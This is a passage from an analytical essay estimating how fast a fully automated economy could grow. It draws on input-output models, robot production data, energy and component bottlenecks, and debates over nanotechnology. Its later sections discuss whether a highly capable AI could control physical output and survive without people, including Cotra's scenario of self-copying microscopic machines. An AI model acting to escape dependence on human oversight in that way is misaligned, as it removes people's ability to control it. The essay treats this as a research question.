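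Binder made a more careful estimate using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's 2017 tables cover about 400 industries. Other government data show what buildings and equipment each industry uses and how quickly they wear out.

The method is easiest to see in an economy with only one product, which serves as both material and machine. If it reinvests everything, its yearly growth rate is

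*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up, *b* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose production uses up half the output, each dollar of output needs 80 cents of capital, and an eighth of the capital wears out every year. Then *g* is 0.5. With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69/*g*, or about 1.4 years.

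With many industries, *a*, *b* and *d* become tables, and the economy must satisfy

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The list *x* gives the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can keep growing and the mix of industries that achieves it.

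Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives growth rates under increasingly demanding assumptions. They correspond to these doubling times:

| Assumption added at each step | Factories run their present hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
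| New buildings and equipment take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on growth. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would double in 2.1 years at present hours. This figure does not allow for mining, delays and consumption. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would probably have roughly the same effect, so Lee's repair problem might not stop growth if other robots could do the repairs.

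Delays matter more when growth is fast. If new capital takes *τ* years to start producing, the growth rate falls from *k* to the value of *g* that satisfies

*g* = *k* e^(−*gτ*)

An economy that could otherwise double in 10 months (*k* = 0.8) would take 14 months with a half-year delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. When delays are long, making machines more productive speeds growth only a little, because each new generation of machines still arrives only after the delay.

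Energy is a tighter limit than machining. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long each industry's capital would take to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. With factories running day and night, machine shops would take about 19 days and machine-tool makers 29. Solar electricity would take 1.6 years. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. One calculation that assumes solar power and four hours of battery storage gives a doubling time of about a year and a half. Binder agrees with a critic that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the actual doubling time would probably be longer.

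All these results assume full automation. Binder acknowledges that this may never happen, but considers that a question about technology rather than economics. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but thinks it gives very little information about how likely it is. The model estimates what would follow if robots learned to do every task, including replacing a spindle, but it can't be used to predict whether they will.

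### A slow start

To grow as fast as possible, an economy needs far more heavy industry than the United States has. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. When capable AI arrived, investors would compete for too few machine tools and construction workers, so prices would rise at first.

The machine-tool shortage might ease fairly quickly, because existing machines stand idle much of the time and, in Binder's model, machinery output doubles within months. Electricity supply would take much longer to expand, because the industry is already large and power plants are expensive. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy output would double in 4.3 years, and again in another 2.3, if the economy invested half its output and new capital took half a year to start working. US private investment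 is now about 18% of GDP, so investing half would be a huge change. If the economy invested 30% and new capital took a year to start working, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

The robots themselves would also have to come from somewhere. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate production in 2025 and how quickly it has been doubling:

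| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing fast, but doubling it is easy while it is tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Robotic arms do more useful work, but their production is growing slowly. Neither trend is a good guide to what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work.

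Wartime production may be a better comparison. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes eventually grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Soviet tank production doubled about every 13 months. But governments could order car factories to make weapons, and America's synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with wartime funding.

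If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting a car factory can be quicker. The estimates assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they are more useful for the first few years than for later growth.

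Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid with a person's abilities and at least 100 million affordable ones. Growth rates alone don't rule out a faster increase. Starting from 16,000 a year, production would reach 100 million a year in about 12 and a half years if it doubled annually, or in half that time if it kept doubling every six months.

### When one part is missing

A precision reducer is a compact gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, including about six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million precision planetary reducers a year, so even if robot makers got all of them, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. There would be enough motors, cameras and batteries for many more.

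More reducers would follow, because manufacturers can make them without the clean rooms that chips need. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. But robots with elaborate hands might need three times as many reducers, and existing suppliers may not have enough capacity for the tiny ones in fingers.

A problem like this might not show up in Binder's tables, because they measure gearboxes in dollars, and a dollar's worth of ordinary conveyor gearboxes can't replace a dollar's worth of precision reducers. A missing input that has no substitute may stop production even if it accounts for a tiny share of costs.

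A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because chip production is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replies that chips make up only a small share of the capital the economy needs, so it could invest more in them to compensate for the delays. But he concedes that he hasn't looked at chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

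Binder's answer may well be right over ten years but wrong over the first three, because spending more only helps if somebody can use the money to build more capacity. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If ASML needed three years to double its output, more orders wouldn't help much in the meantime. An AI could use older kinds of chips, which more companies can make, but it would probably need more of them and more electricity.

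### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder doesn't think a few remaining human tasks would prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one. Output could then grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers, and Binder thinks somebody would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

The full increase in output is possible only if nearly everyone can do the remaining work. If a share *s* of today's work still needs people, and a share *m* of the workforce is able and willing to do it, output can grow by a factor of at most *m*/*s*. If *s* is 0.05 and everyone can do the work, the limit is 20. If only a tenth of workers can learn the jobs and are willing to move to them, the limit is 2.

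The last 5% is also likely to include many different jobs. Suppose robots can do everything in a machine-tool factory except align new spindles, and AI can train only enough people to triple the number of spindle fitters within two years. Machine-tool production could then at most triple in that time, even if many people from other occupations were unemployed. Lee's example of a mine in Chile shows that location matters too, since a worker in Ohio can't clear a blockage there.

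These limits would loosen over time. High wages would attract people to the scarce jobs, and engineers would concentrate on automating those jobs or designing out the need for them. A machine-tool maker might, for example, develop a spindle that aligns itself. Jones and Tonetti model a more gradual change than Binder's starting point, with automation spreading through the production of both goods and ideas. They calibrate their model on the history of US automation, so it is probably a better guide to the years when people still do much of the work.

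Even with the growth Binder describes in reply, an AI could control enormous physical output and still be unable to survive without people. An economy twenty times as large would stop if people refused to do the one task in twenty that machines couldn't do. It would also need more people for that work, because by the time output had grown twentyfold, the whole workforce would be doing it.

### Could growth speed up further?

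Binder's estimate of annual doubling assumes that robots take over today's production methods without changing them. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops this assumption and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. A factory without people doesn't need offices, and cheap robot labour makes it worthwhile to use methods that need more labour but less spending on equipment, including some from 1947. Binder is fairly confident that factories could do without offices, but much less confident about how far each industry could cut its equipment.

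An engineer commenting on the same work proposes shrinking everything. He estimates that a machine shop staffed by people could duplicate itself in about a year. He gets about five weeks with round-the-clock work, shorter-lived equipment and machines a fifth of the usual size, since many processes take less time on smaller parts. Precision would be a problem, though. To fit equally well on a plate a fifth as large, the bores would have to be within about 4 micrometres instead of 21, and the error in their spacing could be only 5 micrometres instead of 25.

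Forethought expects growth to speed up as robot makers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it guesses that the number of robots will double one to five times before robots become half as expensive and their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After six years the number of robots would be infinite, so the pattern must break down at some point. Forethought thinks energy would eventually limit the number of robots.

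Forethought guesses the maximum growth rate by looking at animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that fairly complicated things can copy themselves quickly. Binder gets a similar range from physics. A solar power system designed to last only one year could produce enough energy in ten days to a month to copy itself and the factories that make it. This system would need solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also warns that robots and chips might take longer to copy than the power system because of their long supply chains.

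### Bypassing the factories

Cotra and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggest that a far more intelligent AI might skip most of this industry and start in a biological laboratory. Cotra imagines that the AI's code might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Living things are the best evidence for this idea. A bacterium carries everything it needs to make another bacterium. Smaller things also tend to copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their volume and can absorb materials more quickly. Forethought divides industrial growth into three stages, starting with AI-directed human labour, then robot factories, and finally nanotechnology. Its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls the last stage atomically precise manufacturing,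 which means building objects with control over where each atom goes.

To replace an industry, tiny machines that copy themselves would also have to make larger machines, or make the things that make them. Forethought doubts that bacteria are complex enough, so it uses flies and rats instead. Binder points out that the fastest-growing algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, keep a stable shape at large sizes or carry energy over long distances. More advanced nanotechnology might do all this, but it would still need energy and materials.

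Chemists have argued about whether such machines are possible. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, proposed building things with machines that guide molecules into position. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected in a published exchange in 2003 that mechanical arms couldn't control all the atoms involved in a reaction. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, do precise chemistry without such arms. Smalley answered that these work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. The exchange didn't settle whether some other design could make them.

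Lee doubts that intelligence alone would quickly let an AI do without people. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks very intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but that it might take decades to develop. Cotra expects much more intelligent systems to discover radically new technology faster, and finds it hard to justify a very low probability that AI could do without people quickly.

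Their disagreement is largely about how much an AI could work out by thinking rather than learn from experiments. Cells take hours or days to grow, and an experiment can fail for reasons that no simulation included. An AI could run many experiments at once, but it would need laboratories, chemicals and either people or very capable robots. It would also have to keep its existing chips and power plants working until the new machines could replace them.
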